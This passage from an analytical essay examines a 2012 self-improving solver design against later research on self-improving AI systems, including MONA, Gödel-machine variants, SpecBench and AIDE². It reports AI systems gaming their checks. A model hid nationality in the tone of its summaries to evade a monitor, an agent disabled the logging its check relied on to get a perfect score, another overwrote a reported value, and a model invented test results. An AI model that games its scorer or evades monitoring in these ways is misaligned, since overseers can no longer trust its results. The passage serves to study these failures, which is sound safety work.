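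Demski also compares the inside of the machine to a prediction market, which can reward someone for betting on an assassination and then carrying it out. If parts of the machine gain influence by predicting well, a part that can affect events has a similar incentive to make its predictions come true. It gains most from events to which the other parts assign a low probability.

The bank example does not apply to a solver graded on fixed puzzles. The numbers in jacobt's subset-sum problem stay the same whatever the solver prints, so an answer can't make itself correct. Training therefore can't drift towards self-fulfilling answers, and no part of the solver can gain by changing the facts.

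Once people use the solver, though, its earlier answers can influence later scores. One use jacobt listed was finding models that predict the future. People may act on those predictions, and the operators may later turn the outcomes into new training problems.

The answer to the self-improvement puzzle becomes the next solver. The scorer grades the new program before the loop installs it, so the old solver gets no credit for anything its successor does later. But a solver that already had a long-term aim could write that aim into its successor.

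### An outer layer of selection

Selecting on the current score can favour long-term behaviour if the current score depends on past actions. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, demonstrated this with a game in which a program plays against its own previous move. The rewards are:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −1/2 | −1 |
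| Cooperated last round | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting gives the program half a point more now, whatever it did last round, but cooperating gives it a full point more in the next round. A program that always cooperates gets 0 per round, and one that always defects gets −1/2. Krueger and colleagues trained programs to consider only the current reward, and these programs learned to defect, as intended.

They then added an outer layer called population-based training. It runs many learners side by side and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. It also randomly changes their learning rates. The outer layer ranked learners only by their reward in the last round before each comparison. Even so, learners in large populations often ended up cooperating.

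Under the reward table, a learner that has just switched to defecting gets 1/2 once and −1/2 in every later round, while steady cooperators get 0, so the cooperators are usually ahead by the time the learners are compared. Krueger and colleagues tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000. A larger population is more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner, and shorter intervals between comparisons give the outer layer more chances to copy it.

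The same thing happened in a guessing task. The learner guesses two random numbers that are zero on average, so the best guess for each is zero. But a guess above 0.5 for one of them makes the other zero in the next round. Such a guess adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error in the current round but makes the next round easier. Ordinary learners kept to the best guess for the current round, but learners under the outer layer often did not.

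A learner can come to cooperate without an outer layer. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, learned to cooperate most of the time in 10 of 30 runs, although it too was supposed to consider only the current reward. When a learner rarely changes its behaviour, cooperation mostly follows cooperation and defection mostly follows defection. The learner then compares a reward of 0 for cooperating with −1/2 for defecting, so cooperation looks better. Krueger and colleagues had to start these runs from a specially chosen state and memory; otherwise, Q-learning always ended up defecting.

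The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves the learners between copies of the environment. When a learner cooperates, the benefit then goes to whichever learner arrives next, so cooperating no longer improves its own rank. In most set-ups, swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen without an outer layer, though cooperation still reached 20% with ten learners and a comparison after every round. With swapping, Q-learning never settled into cooperating.

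Swapping did not work in a more complicated test. Krueger and colleagues simulated a news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users become more interested in the topics the service shows them, and those who dislike what they see use it less. The outer layer made recommendations more accurate, but it also made users' interests and the mix of users change faster, because the service can predict clicks better if it changes its audience. Swapping did not noticeably slow these changes. Krueger and colleagues suspect that it doesn't suit this setting because the copies of the environment become less alike over time and need different recommendations.

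jacobt's loop lacks the feature that made cooperation pay. The scorer runs each solver from a fresh start, so nothing a solver did earlier can raise its current score. But the operators might add an outer layer themselves. If they ran a hundred copies of the loop and every month replaced the slowest with copies of the fastest, they would be selecting for whatever helps a line of solvers over many rewrites. Each copy would still accept rewrites greedily.

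Krueger and colleagues also define a version of the game in which cooperating does not reduce the current reward. A learner that considers only that reward has no reason to start or stop cooperating. Similarly, jacobt's loop selects neither for nor against a long-term aim that does not lower the score, and even weak pressure from an outer layer could decide whether that aim spreads.

### Keeping training short-sighted

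MONA, a method from Google DeepMind, tries to keep training short-sighted while still producing programs that act with foresight. One of its authors is Rohin Shah, who had disputed the inference from utility maximisation to danger. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning judges each action by

reward now + expected later rewards,

whereas MONA judges it by

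reward now + approval.

Approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful an action will be later, made without seeing what the action leads to. A program trained on approval can learn a long plan, but only if each step looks sensible to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues designed this method to prevent multi-step cheating, where an early action makes a later cheat possible.

In one experiment with MONA, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for writing correct tests and for passing them. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct tests that all had the same output, so that trivial code would pass. This earned a high reward, but the code did badly on better tests that the model had not seen. Both methods used the same rewards for each step, but under MONA the model earned less reward overall and wrote better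 code.

In another experiment, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning nationality, then made a decision from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the right decision every time, and whether the applicant had money left over predicted it 70% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to encode nationality in the tone of the summary. For example, it described an English applicant's finances more sceptically than an otherwise identical Welsh applicant's. Under MONA, the model did about as well as it could without using nationality, and changing the applicant's nationality did not affect its decisions.

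In a simple grid game, an agent gets a point for pushing a box into a hole, and the game ends when a camera sees the box go in. An agent that blocks the camera with one box can score twice. Agents trained with a longer horizon learned to block the camera, but agents trained to look only one step ahead did not.

MONA is likely to make a system less capable whenever the overseer would not recognise the best strategy as good. AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol looked like a mistake to leading players, so an overseer would probably not have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues proposed MONA for future systems whose strategies people can no longer evaluate, and did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025.

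This protection also requires that approval not depend on later outcomes. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval in the loan task on the decisions of a frozen copy of the model, the summaries began to encode nationality again. Training that scores only the current step can therefore still encourage long-term plans if that score reflects what happens later.

MONA does not prevent cheating within a single step, so Farquhar and colleagues advise designers to keep each step too small for the agent to do unacceptable harm in it. jacobt's loop instead treats a whole run of the solver as one step and doubles the run's length after every failure. The loop still limits planning across runs, but the solver has more and more room to plan within each run. A run confined to a sandbox and a fixed puzzle may still be harmless, but that depends on the isolation, not on greedy acceptance.

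Farquhar and colleagues also state that MONA removes an incentive but does not guarantee how a model will behave. A model that acquired a tendency to cheat from another part of its training could still cheat over several steps. The same gap between the rule and the program weakens premise 4.

### Giving a version credit for its descendants

Greedy acceptance may also make the loop worse at improving the solver. Take the plain solver from the earlier worked example, which scores 0.45 on 1,000 problems. Adding a planning module and using it raises the score to 0.55. Adding the module without yet using it only makes the program longer, and the score drops to 0.35. The loop rejects that intermediate version, so a solver has to add the module and start using it in a single rewrite.

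jacobt had allowed that the loop might get stuck in this way, and a commenter predicted that it would "wallow forever in local maxima". jacobt replied to a similar objection that the solver would eventually find any better program, if only by trying every possibility. In practice this could take too long. There are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ programs of 100 bits, which is roughly 13 characters. At a billion programs per second, trying them all would take about 40 trillion years.

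Designers of self-improving systems have long looked for ways to avoid short-sighted selection. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the success-story algorithm, developed by Jürgen Schmidhuber and others in the 1990s, which undoes changes unless they are followed by a higher long-term rate of reward. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine (2003), a theoretical design, rewrites itself only when it can prove that doing so raises its expected utility. The system in *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) keeps an archive of all its versions. It solved 50% of a set of software tasks, compared with 23% without the archive, according to figures reprinted in *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (2026).

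The Huxley-Gödel Machine goes further by changing which versions count as promising. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, call favouring high-scoring versions "overly greedy". Their system improves coding agents that edit their own code. Every edited copy joins a family tree, and at each step the system either tests an existing agent on one more task or has one produce a new copy. It chooses a parent based on the agent's clade, a term from biology for an ancestor and all its descendants.

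The quantity they want to know is clade-metaproductivity, or CMP. For an agent a, in the simplest case,

CMP(a) = E[ highest performance of any agent in a's clade when the search ends ].

Nobody can observe this in advance, so the system estimates it from the tests run so far:

estimated CMP(a) = tasks passed by the clade / tasks attempted by the clade.

Suppose agent A passes 12 of 20 tasks and its three children pass 24 of 60 between them, while agent B passes 10 of 20 and its three children pass 38 of 60. A greedy rule would extend A, which scores 60% against B's 50%. The estimated CMP includes the children's results, which gives 36/80 = 45% for A and 48/80 = 60% for B, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine is more likely to extend B. It chooses partly at random so that agents with few test results also get a chance. It tests strong agents more often than weak ones, which moves the estimate closer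 to the best performance in the clade. At the end, it returns the agent with the best results of its own, allowing for some uncertainty.

Wang and colleagues compared such measures with how much agents' lines of descent improved. On two coding benchmarks, the correlations were 0.78 and 0.63 for their estimate, but between 0.27 and 0.44 for the measures used by two earlier systems. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests agents on real software problems, their best agent solved 56.67% of the tasks, compared with 53.33% for the better of the earlier systems. The search also reduced processor time by a factor of 2.38.

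Other developers have adopted the idea. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, kept this method of choosing parents and let agents learn from comparisons between several attempts. The University of Cambridge's *who evaluates the evaluator* (2026) describes a system that uses clade scores to credit edits that don't raise benchmark results immediately. It is less certain that agents found this way are better at improving other agents. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) describes a test of another system, AIDE², in which an agent found by search and one engineered by people each tried to improve the same starting program. They finished at 0.780 and 0.782, a result that AIDE²'s developers called inconclusive.

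A version can now benefit from what its descendants do, which is the change that matters for premise 4. Wang and colleagues note that a search might first improve the ability to self-improve, while benchmark performance suffers, and only later work on performance. jacobt's argument depended on the loop never rewarding that kind of sacrifice. Selection can now favour cooperation with later descendants, which the 2012 commenter was glad to see ruled out.

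Credit still comes only from benchmark tasks. Wang and colleagues' theory assumes that the test environment resets between trials, so an agent can't improve its descendants' chances by altering the tests. But it can pass on code. If one version adds a function that is useless by itself, and its grandchild uses that function to cheat on a test, the grandchild's high score raises the estimated CMP of both versions. jacobt's loop would have rejected the useless function when it first appeared.

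## How rewriting finds loopholes in a fixed scoring rule

A useless function can help a later version cheat only if the test allows cheating. According to premise 5 it doesn't, because the only way to get a high score from a fixed, isolated scorer is to solve the problems. But if anything else can raise the score, the loop will select for that as readily as for skill.

A loophole is a way to raise the score without doing what people meant the score to measure. Researchers usually call using a loophole "reward hacking". The definition doesn't require intent, and a program can use a loophole without containing any representation of the scorer.

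### Finding loopholes by chance

In the discussion of the original comment, jacobt agreed that a new solver could exploit a faulty scorer, but saw no reason the current solver would be more likely than chance to write one that did. Chance may be enough, because the loop tries many rewrites, keeps the one with the best score, and has no way to distinguish an error in the score from a real gain.

Suppose that rewrites differ in real ability with a standard deviation of 3 points, and that the score misstates each one's ability by a random error with a standard deviation of 4 points. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5 points. If both are normally distributed, the best-scoring rewrite will on average look like this:

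| Rewrites tried | Winner's score above the average | Part that is real | Part that is error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| 100 | 13 | 5 | 8 |
| 10,000 | 19 | 7 | 12 |

More attempts produce a better solver, which is why people use the method, but they also produce a score that increasingly overstates the solver's ability. Rerunning jacobt's scorer would not help, because it is deterministic and makes the same error about the same program every time. The error also blocks later progress. After 100 attempts, the typical winner is 5 points better than average but scores 13 points better, so a later rewrite that is 10 points better than average and scored accurately would lose to it.

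Some errors are much larger than this. Suppose a fault in the scorer adds 50 points to any program that triggers it, and one rewrite in 10,000 does so by accident. The chance of producing at least one such rewrite is about 1% in 100 attempts, 63% in 10,000 and 95% in 30,000. Once one appears, the extra points give it the highest score. The short exploit that scored 0.99 in the earlier worked example is the extreme case.

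A capable solver needs less luck to find a loophole, because the self-improvement puzzle includes the scorer's source code, which the solver can search for faults. It can exploit a fault without intending to cheat, because the puzzle is to write a program that this code grades highly, and a program that does so by exploiting a fault is a correct answer.

In a study that preceded SpecBench, Zhao and colleagues measured the effect of longer searches. They had AI agents speed up kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. The agents could see how fast each kernel ran by itself, but not whether it sped up the training of a whole model. The share of tasks in which the visible result improved without any real improvement rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100.

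### Kinds of loophole

Some programs fit the particular problems they are graded on. Codex's table of stored results was a blatant example. Zhao and colleagues found a milder form when they gave agents ten problems in areas such as scheduling and packing, and showed them their scores on a limited set of test cases. In 46.8% of the attempts, the program improved on those cases but not on the full set.

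A flawed scorer can reward bad work on any problem. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) describe a search for an AI agent that writes scientific papers, which another AI agent reviews. In one control run, they kept the reviewer unchanged. By the end, it accepted all 75 papers used for scoring, a far higher acceptance rate than that of human reviewers. On papers that people had already judged, its verdict was right only 78% of the time.

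A program may also change what the scorer reads. In Saponati's experiment with a score that never moved, GPT-5.5 overwrote the reported value.

Another kind of loophole uses resources that the scorer doesn't count. Codex filled its table by running the test programs through GCC, a C compiler already on the machine, and the tests checked only whether the final output was right. The 2012 design has a similar loophole. During a long self-improvement run, a solver could take a trillion steps to solve the training problems and store the answers in its successor. The successor would lose points only for the steps needed to print the answers and for the length of the list.

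Finally, an answer can pass the check and do harm when someone uses it. In 73.8% of the attempts on the kernel tasks, the new kernel was faster by itself but failed in training, slowed it down or made it no faster. *Yet another safe oracle AI proposal* gives the more alarming example of software that meets its specification but has a "bug" that breaks into computers on the internet and connects them to the solver. jacobt considered this very unlikely because the solver is short-sighted. That may be a good reason not to expect sabotage, but an answer can do harm that nobody planned. When a reader suggested that a design might turn out to cause cancer, jacobt replied that people would probably have invented it anyway. That is reasonable for designs people were about to find, but the solver is supposed to find designs they could not.

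The problem set can also be corrupted. Roesner and Kohno (2026) showed in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* that the effects on self-modifying coding agents often persist even after the agents evolve further on clean problems.

### What jacobt's safeguards stop

jacobt relied on three safeguards. The machine stays disconnected from the internet until the solver has produced its answer, every candidate gets the same computing budget, and the solver cannot rewrite the scorer.

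| Loophole | Isolation | Fixed budget | Scorer that the solver cannot rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting the training problems | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Fault in the scorer | Limits the damage during a run | No effect | No effect |
| Changing what the scorer reads | Only if the sandbox also holds | No effect | Protects the code, but not necessarily the stored score |
| Uncounted resources | Stops the use of outside computers | Stops extra steps, but not the use of stored work | No effect |
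| Answers that do harm when used | Ends when the answer leaves the machine | No effect | No effect |

A reader of the original comment raised the common fear that a powerful problem solver would decide it needed more computing power and consume the Earth to get it. jacobt replied that this would not raise the score, because the scorer gives each candidate a fixed computing budget. The reader objected that the scorer could monitor only the hardware it was set up to monitor, and suggested that "extra hardware" would be hard to define formally. The step counter partly answers this objection, since a step on a faster machine still counts as one step. But it would not count work done on a different machine, so the budget holds only if candidates are isolated from other machines.

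A solver that can't rewrite the scorer can't replace it with an easier test. But any fault in the scorer then remains until a person notices it, and such faults are easy to miss, since even jacobt's ten-line example of an answer checker had one.

jacobt expected that a loophole that got past all three safeguards would at worst produce a bad answer, not an underhanded one. A bad answer to a puzzle is harmless, but whether a bad design for a drug or a bridge does harm depends on whether anyone notices that it is bad.

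An early commenter called jacobt's proposal better than average, but warned that failing to imagine a loophole in a loosely described algorithm is far from a proof of safety. jacobt agreed that the proposal needed more discussion, and argued that if general problem-solving is possible, some algorithm must solve the problems well without cheating. This is true, but the loop keeps whichever program scores highest, so an algorithm that doesn't cheat would have to outscore those that do. The warning also applies to the table above, which covers only the kinds of loophole that people have already noticed.

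### SpecBench

In May 2026 Zhao and colleagues published SpecBench, a set of 30 programming tasks that measures how far a program's score on visible tests can overstate its quality. The tasks range from a reader for a simple data format, at about 1,500 lines, to an operating system kernel, at about 110,000. The agent gets a written specification and a set of visible tests, each covering one feature. The held-out tests combine those features as a real user would. For example, the visible tests for a database check joining two tables and grouping rows separately, while a held-out test checks that the program can join two tables and group the result. The held-out tests add no requirements beyond the specification, and each task has a reference program that passes all the tests.

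The measure is

gap = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed.

The experiments took about 2,000 runs with Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode, an open-source tool that the researchers paired with several other models. Nearly all the agents came close to full marks on the visible tests, but their scores on the held-out tests varied widely. Claude Code's average gap between the two scores was 43 to 48 percentage points, depending on how the search chose which version to work on next.

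The gap was larger on longer tasks. For every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program, the 90th percentile of the gap rose by about 27 points (the paper's abstract gives 28). The worst gap was 21 points on programs of under 10,000 lines and 100 points on those of over 25,000. The relationship is loose (R² = 0.21), and length may not be the only cause, because the long tasks also have fewer tests per line. The short tasks average 53 visible tests and the long ones 54, or one test per 96 lines and one per 840 respectively. Zhao and colleagues attribute the trend to interactions between features, which increase in number much faster than the tests do.

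Deliberate exploits such as the lookup table were rare. More often, an agent wrote separate code for each feature and the pieces did not work together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, because the code for grouping rows could not find columns that came from a join. Zhao and colleagues count any positive gap between visible and held-out scores as reward hacking. That seems too broad, because a poor programmer who passes easy tests and fails hard ones would also have a gap, and the gaps were larger for weaker models. Whether a gap comes from hacking or poor programming matters less for premise 5, because the loop would keep the program in either case.

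A gap can appear even when people supervise the work closely. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote Claude's C Compiler, a program of 186,000 lines, under continuous human supervision, and nobody had tuned it for SpecBench. The compiler had passed a well-known suite of more than 900 test programs. On SpecBench it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. Almost all of the difference came from programs containing errors, such as a function call with too many arguments. A C compiler should reject these, but this one compiled them. The well-known suite checks only that valid programs run correctly, so it had never penalised the compiler for accepting invalid ones.

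Longer searches did not reliably close the gap, and in several set-ups the worst gaps grew. One of the three search strategies tested always kept the version with the best visible score, much as jacobt's loop does. Codex had its largest gap under this strategy, but OpenCode did worse under a different one.

### Held-out problems

Held-out problems are the obvious remedy, and jacobt suggested using them to tune the complexity penalty. Their main drawback is the work of writing them. SpecBench needed 2,783 held-out tests in addition to its 1,779 visible ones, and it still can't prove that a program is correct.

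Held-out problems also stop giving an unbiased estimate of a solver's performance once programmers use them to choose that solver. If programmers try 50 values of the penalty and keep the one whose solver does best on the held-out set, they are picking the best of 50 noisy scores. They then need another set of problems that they haven't used to make any choice.

Showing the agents harder tests from the start did not reliably narrow the gap. When Zhao and colleagues added tests of combined features to the visible set, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on one database task but rose by 25 points on the C compiler task. It barely changed on several other tasks.

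The earlier study tested a simpler remedy, having the model review its own search for signs that it was exploiting the test. When the model did this after each improvement in the score, the rate of reward hacking fell from 78.5% to 59.1% on the kernel tasks but rose from 44.1% to 64.8% on the scheduling and packing problems.

### Hidden scorers

Hiding the scorer from the solver would prevent the solver from studying it, but would require a change to the 2012 design. The solver would have to submit programs and learn only their grades, or only whether the loop had accepted them.

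Hiding the scorer's code would prevent a solver from reading it to find faults, but the loop would still select rewrites that exploit a fault by chance. Hiding the code would also slow legitimate progress, because the solver would need a full grading run to learn anything about a rewrite.

Iacob and colleagues hide part of the scoring from the agent that edits the others. It can see their results on training tasks, but not on the separate tasks that decide which versions survive. Even so, the unchanged reviewer ended up accepting every paper. The editing agent could see that reviewer's verdicts on other papers, and a reviewer's weakness is likely to carry over from one paper to the next.

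### Scorers that change

The Red Queen Gödel Machine (Iacob et al., June 2026) replaces its reviewers during the search. It is named after the biological hypothesis that each species must keep adapting because its competitors do. The system extends the Huxley-Gödel Machine and chooses which agents to develop in the same way.

The search runs in periods called epochs. The reviewer stays fixed within an epoch so that all writers face the same standard. Meanwhile, the system develops rival reviewers and tests them on papers that people have already accepted or rejected. At the end of the epoch, a rival replaces the current reviewer only if it did better on those papers. After a replacement, the system erases every score that depended on the old reviewer, since scores from different reviewers are not comparable.

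To guard against luck, the comparison uses a cautious estimate of each reviewer's true accuracy. If a reviewer has judged S papers correctly and F incorrectly, its rating is the 5th percentile of a Beta(1 + S, 1 + F) distribution. A reviewer that is right on 9 papers out of 10 is rated about 0.64, so it loses to one that is right on 80 out of 100, which is rated about 0.73.

After replacing a reviewer, the system can also pool the AI-written papers that the old reviewer had accepted and reward later reviewers for rejecting them. This targets whatever the writers had learned to exploit. A reviewer found by the older method, without the pool, accepted AI-written papers 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as human ones. A reviewer selected with the pool accepted 32% of human papers and about 30% of AI-written ones, but it agreed with the human verdict on 80% of papers, compared with 84% for its predecessor.

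It is hard to say how much better the resulting writers are. Four AI reviewers accepted an average of 40.5% of their papers, compared with 21.8% for the best writer found with a fixed reviewer. But the reviewers' individual acceptance rates for the new writer ranged from 5% to 86%, and no human experts judged the papers. On software tasks with executable tests, adding a changing code reviewer raised the pass rate on 28 held-out tasks from 75.0% to 82.1%, a difference of two tasks.

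The full search on those software tasks used about 14% more tokens, the units of text that models process, than the search without the reviewer. Regrading old work after each replacement could have used far more, but the system doubles the interval between checkpoints, so a search with 12,288 evaluations never has to redo more than 24,576. Collecting the human judgements takes more resources than the regrading. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that the reviewers can drift if those judgements are weak or biased, and that even good judgements limit how far the reviewers can improve. The design therefore still depends on a fixed standard, now used to grade the reviewers, and a loophole in it would affect both the reviewers and the work they grade.

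### Proving each rewrite

A reader of the original comment asked how anyone could verify that such complicated programs did what people wanted, since no one could write out a proof. jacobt proposed testing them on the training problems. Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) had already described a self-improving system that relies on proofs instead.

The Gödel machine starts with a problem-solving program, a program that searches for proofs, and a set of axioms. The axioms describe its hardware, its own initial code, what its designers know about the environment, and a utility function, such as the total reward it can expect over its remaining lifetime. It carries out a rewrite only after proving, from these axioms, that

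utility of rewriting now > utility of continuing to search.

The machine rejects a small gain now if continuing to search would be worth more, since it might find a better rewrite later. Schmidhuber therefore calls the strategy "not greedy" and proves that each accepted rewrite is the best choice relative to the axioms. The machine may rewrite any of its software, including the proof searcher and the utility function, if the new version is provably better by the old utility function.

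A proof rules out lucky scores because it covers every case the axioms describe, not just a sample of problems. It does not repair a bad utility function. In Schmidhuber's example, the machine gets the most reward by repeatedly activating a pleasure centre as quickly as possible. It might then delete most of its software, including the proof searcher, because running that software takes time. If the axioms leave out something people care about, a rewrite that damages it can still have a valid proof.

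Finding proofs also takes a great deal of computation, and for many good rewrites the machine could not find one. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine must ignore some real improvements even with unlimited resources, and many more with limited ones. Schmidhuber's initial proof searcher divides its time among short programs that generate proofs, and each additional bit of length halves a program's share. A 50-bit program, about six characters long, gets roughly one part in 10¹⁵ of the time.

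The Gödel machine is also a utility maximiser, the kind of design jacobt was trying to avoid. Schmidhuber notes that a machine with a lifetime of 100 years might spend ten of them building itself faster hardware from the physical resources around it, if it could prove that this would increase its reward.

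## What self-improving systems scored on benchmarks have done

People can rarely prove that a rewrite will help, so the builders of recent self-improving systems test each one, much as jacobt proposed. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that edits its own code and is tested on programming tasks. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues describe AIDE², a system that rewrites an agent for machine learning research. They work for Weco AI, which sells a research agent of this kind. Both systems leave the underlying language models unchanged and rewrite only the code around them, meaning the prompts, tools, memory and working procedure.

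| | 2012 design | Darwin Gödel Machine | AIDE² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | Program that people write by hand | Simple agent with two tools, running on a language model | Stripped-down research agent, running on a language model |
| Problem set | Puzzles with quick answer checkers | Software repairs or programming exercises | Machine learning, contest-style programming and agent-building tasks |
| Writer of the rewrites | Current solver | An earlier version of the agent, after another model suggests a change | A separate agent that people engineered |
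| Acceptance rule | Higher score than the current solver | Keep every version that can still edit code | Higher private grade than the current best |
| Complexity penalty | 0.1 points per unit of compressed length | None | None, but a fixed budget of money per task |
| What can change | The whole solver | Code around the model | Code around the model |
| What stays fixed | Problems, scorer and loop | Model, scorer and archive rules | Models and selection rule |

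AIDE² uses jacobt's acceptance rule, but the agent being revised does not write its own successor. The Darwin Gödel Machine edits itself, but keeps versions that jacobt's loop would discard.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The system starts with an archive of one agent, which has a tool for running commands and another for viewing and overwriting whole files. In each round, the system picks a parent agent from the archive. OpenAI's o1 model reads the record of a task that the parent failed and suggests one general improvement, which the parent makes in a copy of its own code. The new agent then attempts ten tasks, and more if it does well. It joins the archive if it can still edit code, whatever its score. In the experiment on SWE-bench, a benchmark of repairs to real software, about half of the new agents could still edit code.

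An agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

1 / (1 + e^(−10(p − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + c),

where p is the share of tasks it solves and c is the number of its working children. An agent that solves half the tasks and has four children gets 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. One that solves 30% and has no children gets 0.12, so the system is slightly more likely to choose the weaker agent. This gives unpromising versions a chance to lead somewhere.

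After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0%. The best agents had gained tools for viewing and replacing parts of a file, and they made several attempts at a task and picked the best one. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, success rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used during the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The gain was almost a third smaller on the full benchmark, as one would expect when the winner is chosen by its score on a small sample.

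Zhang and colleagues compared the system with three altered versions. The Polyglot figures here are for the 50 search tasks.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The original agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive: always edits the latest working version | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Always edits the highest-scoring version | 39.7% | 30.0% |

The version without an archive builds on its latest rewrite even if that rewrite made things worse, which jacobt's loop would never do. The version in the last row is closer to greedy acceptance. It achieved about two thirds of the full system's gain on both benchmarks, so greedy acceptance seems to slow progress without preventing it. The second row suggests that agents also became better at editing agents. But one run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000, and Zhang and colleagues report repeat runs only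 for the full system on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7%.

o1 could see the hidden tests for the tasks that an agent had failed, so it could have suggested storing the answers. Zhang and colleagues inspected the rewrites and found no sign of this. The results on other benchmarks support them, because stored answers would be useless there. The agent developed on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of Polyglot, about twice as much as the original agent, and the one developed on Polyglot solved 24.5% of SWE-bench. When the researchers swapped in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the code developed on SWE-bench raised that model's success there from 19.0% to 59.5%. On Polyglot, however, the evolved code helped two replacement models by only 1.3 and 1.2 points. Zhang and colleagues count this as transfer, but gains that small could easily be noise.

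In a later rerun, however, the agents improved only on the tasks used to select them. Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, ran the Darwin Gödel Machine on a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and selected agents on 60 tasks from the SWE-bench Pro benchmark. Over three runs, success on those tasks rose by an average of 26.7 points. It fell by 1.3 points on Polyglot and by 0.7 points on the version of SWE-bench used in 2025.

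### A perfect score without a solution

Zhang and colleagues also tried to use the system to fix a fault. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a very long history to read, it sometimes wrote a command and made up its result without running it. In one case it reported that six tests had passed when it had run none.

Researchers scored each new version of a self-improving system on three SWE-bench tasks. On each task, a version could earn up to one point for not inventing results. If it invented none, it could earn up to one more for using tools throughout, so the highest possible average was 2.0. The search ran for 150 rounds. One version reached 1.67 without interfering with the check, after its ancestors had improved the records of tool use and tried ways of removing invented results. Another reached 2.0 after only two modifications, without fixing the problem of invented results. Its last rewrite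 stopped recording the information that the check relied on, despite an instruction to leave that information alone.

Zhang and colleagues do not establish whether the model meant to defeat the check, but its intent would not affect selection. jacobt's loop would have selected the version that scored 2.0 over the honest one and kept it permanently, because no rewrite can beat a perfect score and the loop counts a tie as a failure. According to Premise 5, a program can satisfy a fixed, isolated scorer only by solving the problems. This scorer was fixed, and a program satisfied it completely without solving the problem.

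The experimenters had hidden the checking code from the agent. They found that this kind of hacking was more frequent when the agent could see the code, though they give no rates. The 2012 solver can always see its checking code.

jacobt's scorer would be harder to fool in this particular way. It runs the solver and checks the answer itself, whereas the 2025 check relied on records written by the agent's own code. But a checker that sees only answers can't detect how a solver arrived at them, for example whether it tried to reach a network on the way. Anyone who wanted the score to cover such behaviour would need records of it, and those records would have to come from something the solver can't edit.

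### AIDE² and its private grade

AIDE², published in September 2026, uses one score to guide the agent and another to decide whether to keep it. The agent receives a program and a public score to improve. It tries out changes until it has spent a fixed sum, then submits one version of the program. The system tests that version on private data the agent has never seen, and the agent's grade is its average result across all tasks. A second agent, the company's own product, reads the earlier versions of the first agent and their grades, then proposes a rewrite. The rewrite replaces the current best agent only if it gets a higher grade.

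If a rewrite makes the agent better at exploiting quirks in the public data, its public scores rise but its private scores do not, and the loop rejects it. Across three runs, about a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the current best agent on the public score. A loop that selected on the public score would have accepted them. Some may have been rejected by chance, since grades vary from run to run. The private data is also not fully isolated, because the second agent sees every earlier grade and could gradually fit its proposals to that data.

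The budget covers both the language model and the computing time for running solutions, so an agent can't raise its grade just by searching for longer. Any real gain has to come from using the same money better.

In the eight-day main run, the loop accepted seven of 99 proposed rewrites, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. The company's product, which people had developed over two years, scored 0.749. In two further runs, the loop accepted two and four rewrites.

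These counts are less impressive than they look. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, an October 2026 audit of research on self-improving systems, includes a calculation of what luck alone would produce. Suppose that 99 proposals are all exactly as good as the starting agent, and their scores differ only by independent random errors. The first proposal has a 1 in 2 chance of beating the starting agent, the second a 1 in 3 chance of being the best so far, and so on. The expected number of acceptances is

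1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2.

AIDE²'s three runs averaged 4.3 acceptances. By the same reasoning, about 11% of runs in which nothing improved would have seven or more acceptances. The winning score in such runs would also rise, by about 2.5 times the standard deviation of the errors. If that standard deviation were 0.01, luck would account for 0.025 of the 0.075 rise.

Tests on tasks that were not used for selection are much better evidence, and they show that AIDE²'s main run did produce a better agent. On a benchmark of programming contests, the final agent averaged 1,790 points, compared with 1,536 for the starting agent and 1,511 for the company's product, with standard errors between 9 and 35. The final agent also beat the starting agent on two machine learning benchmarks and on improving a physics-based weather model, a kind of problem that was not among the selection tasks.

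### Less hacking and a repaired scorer

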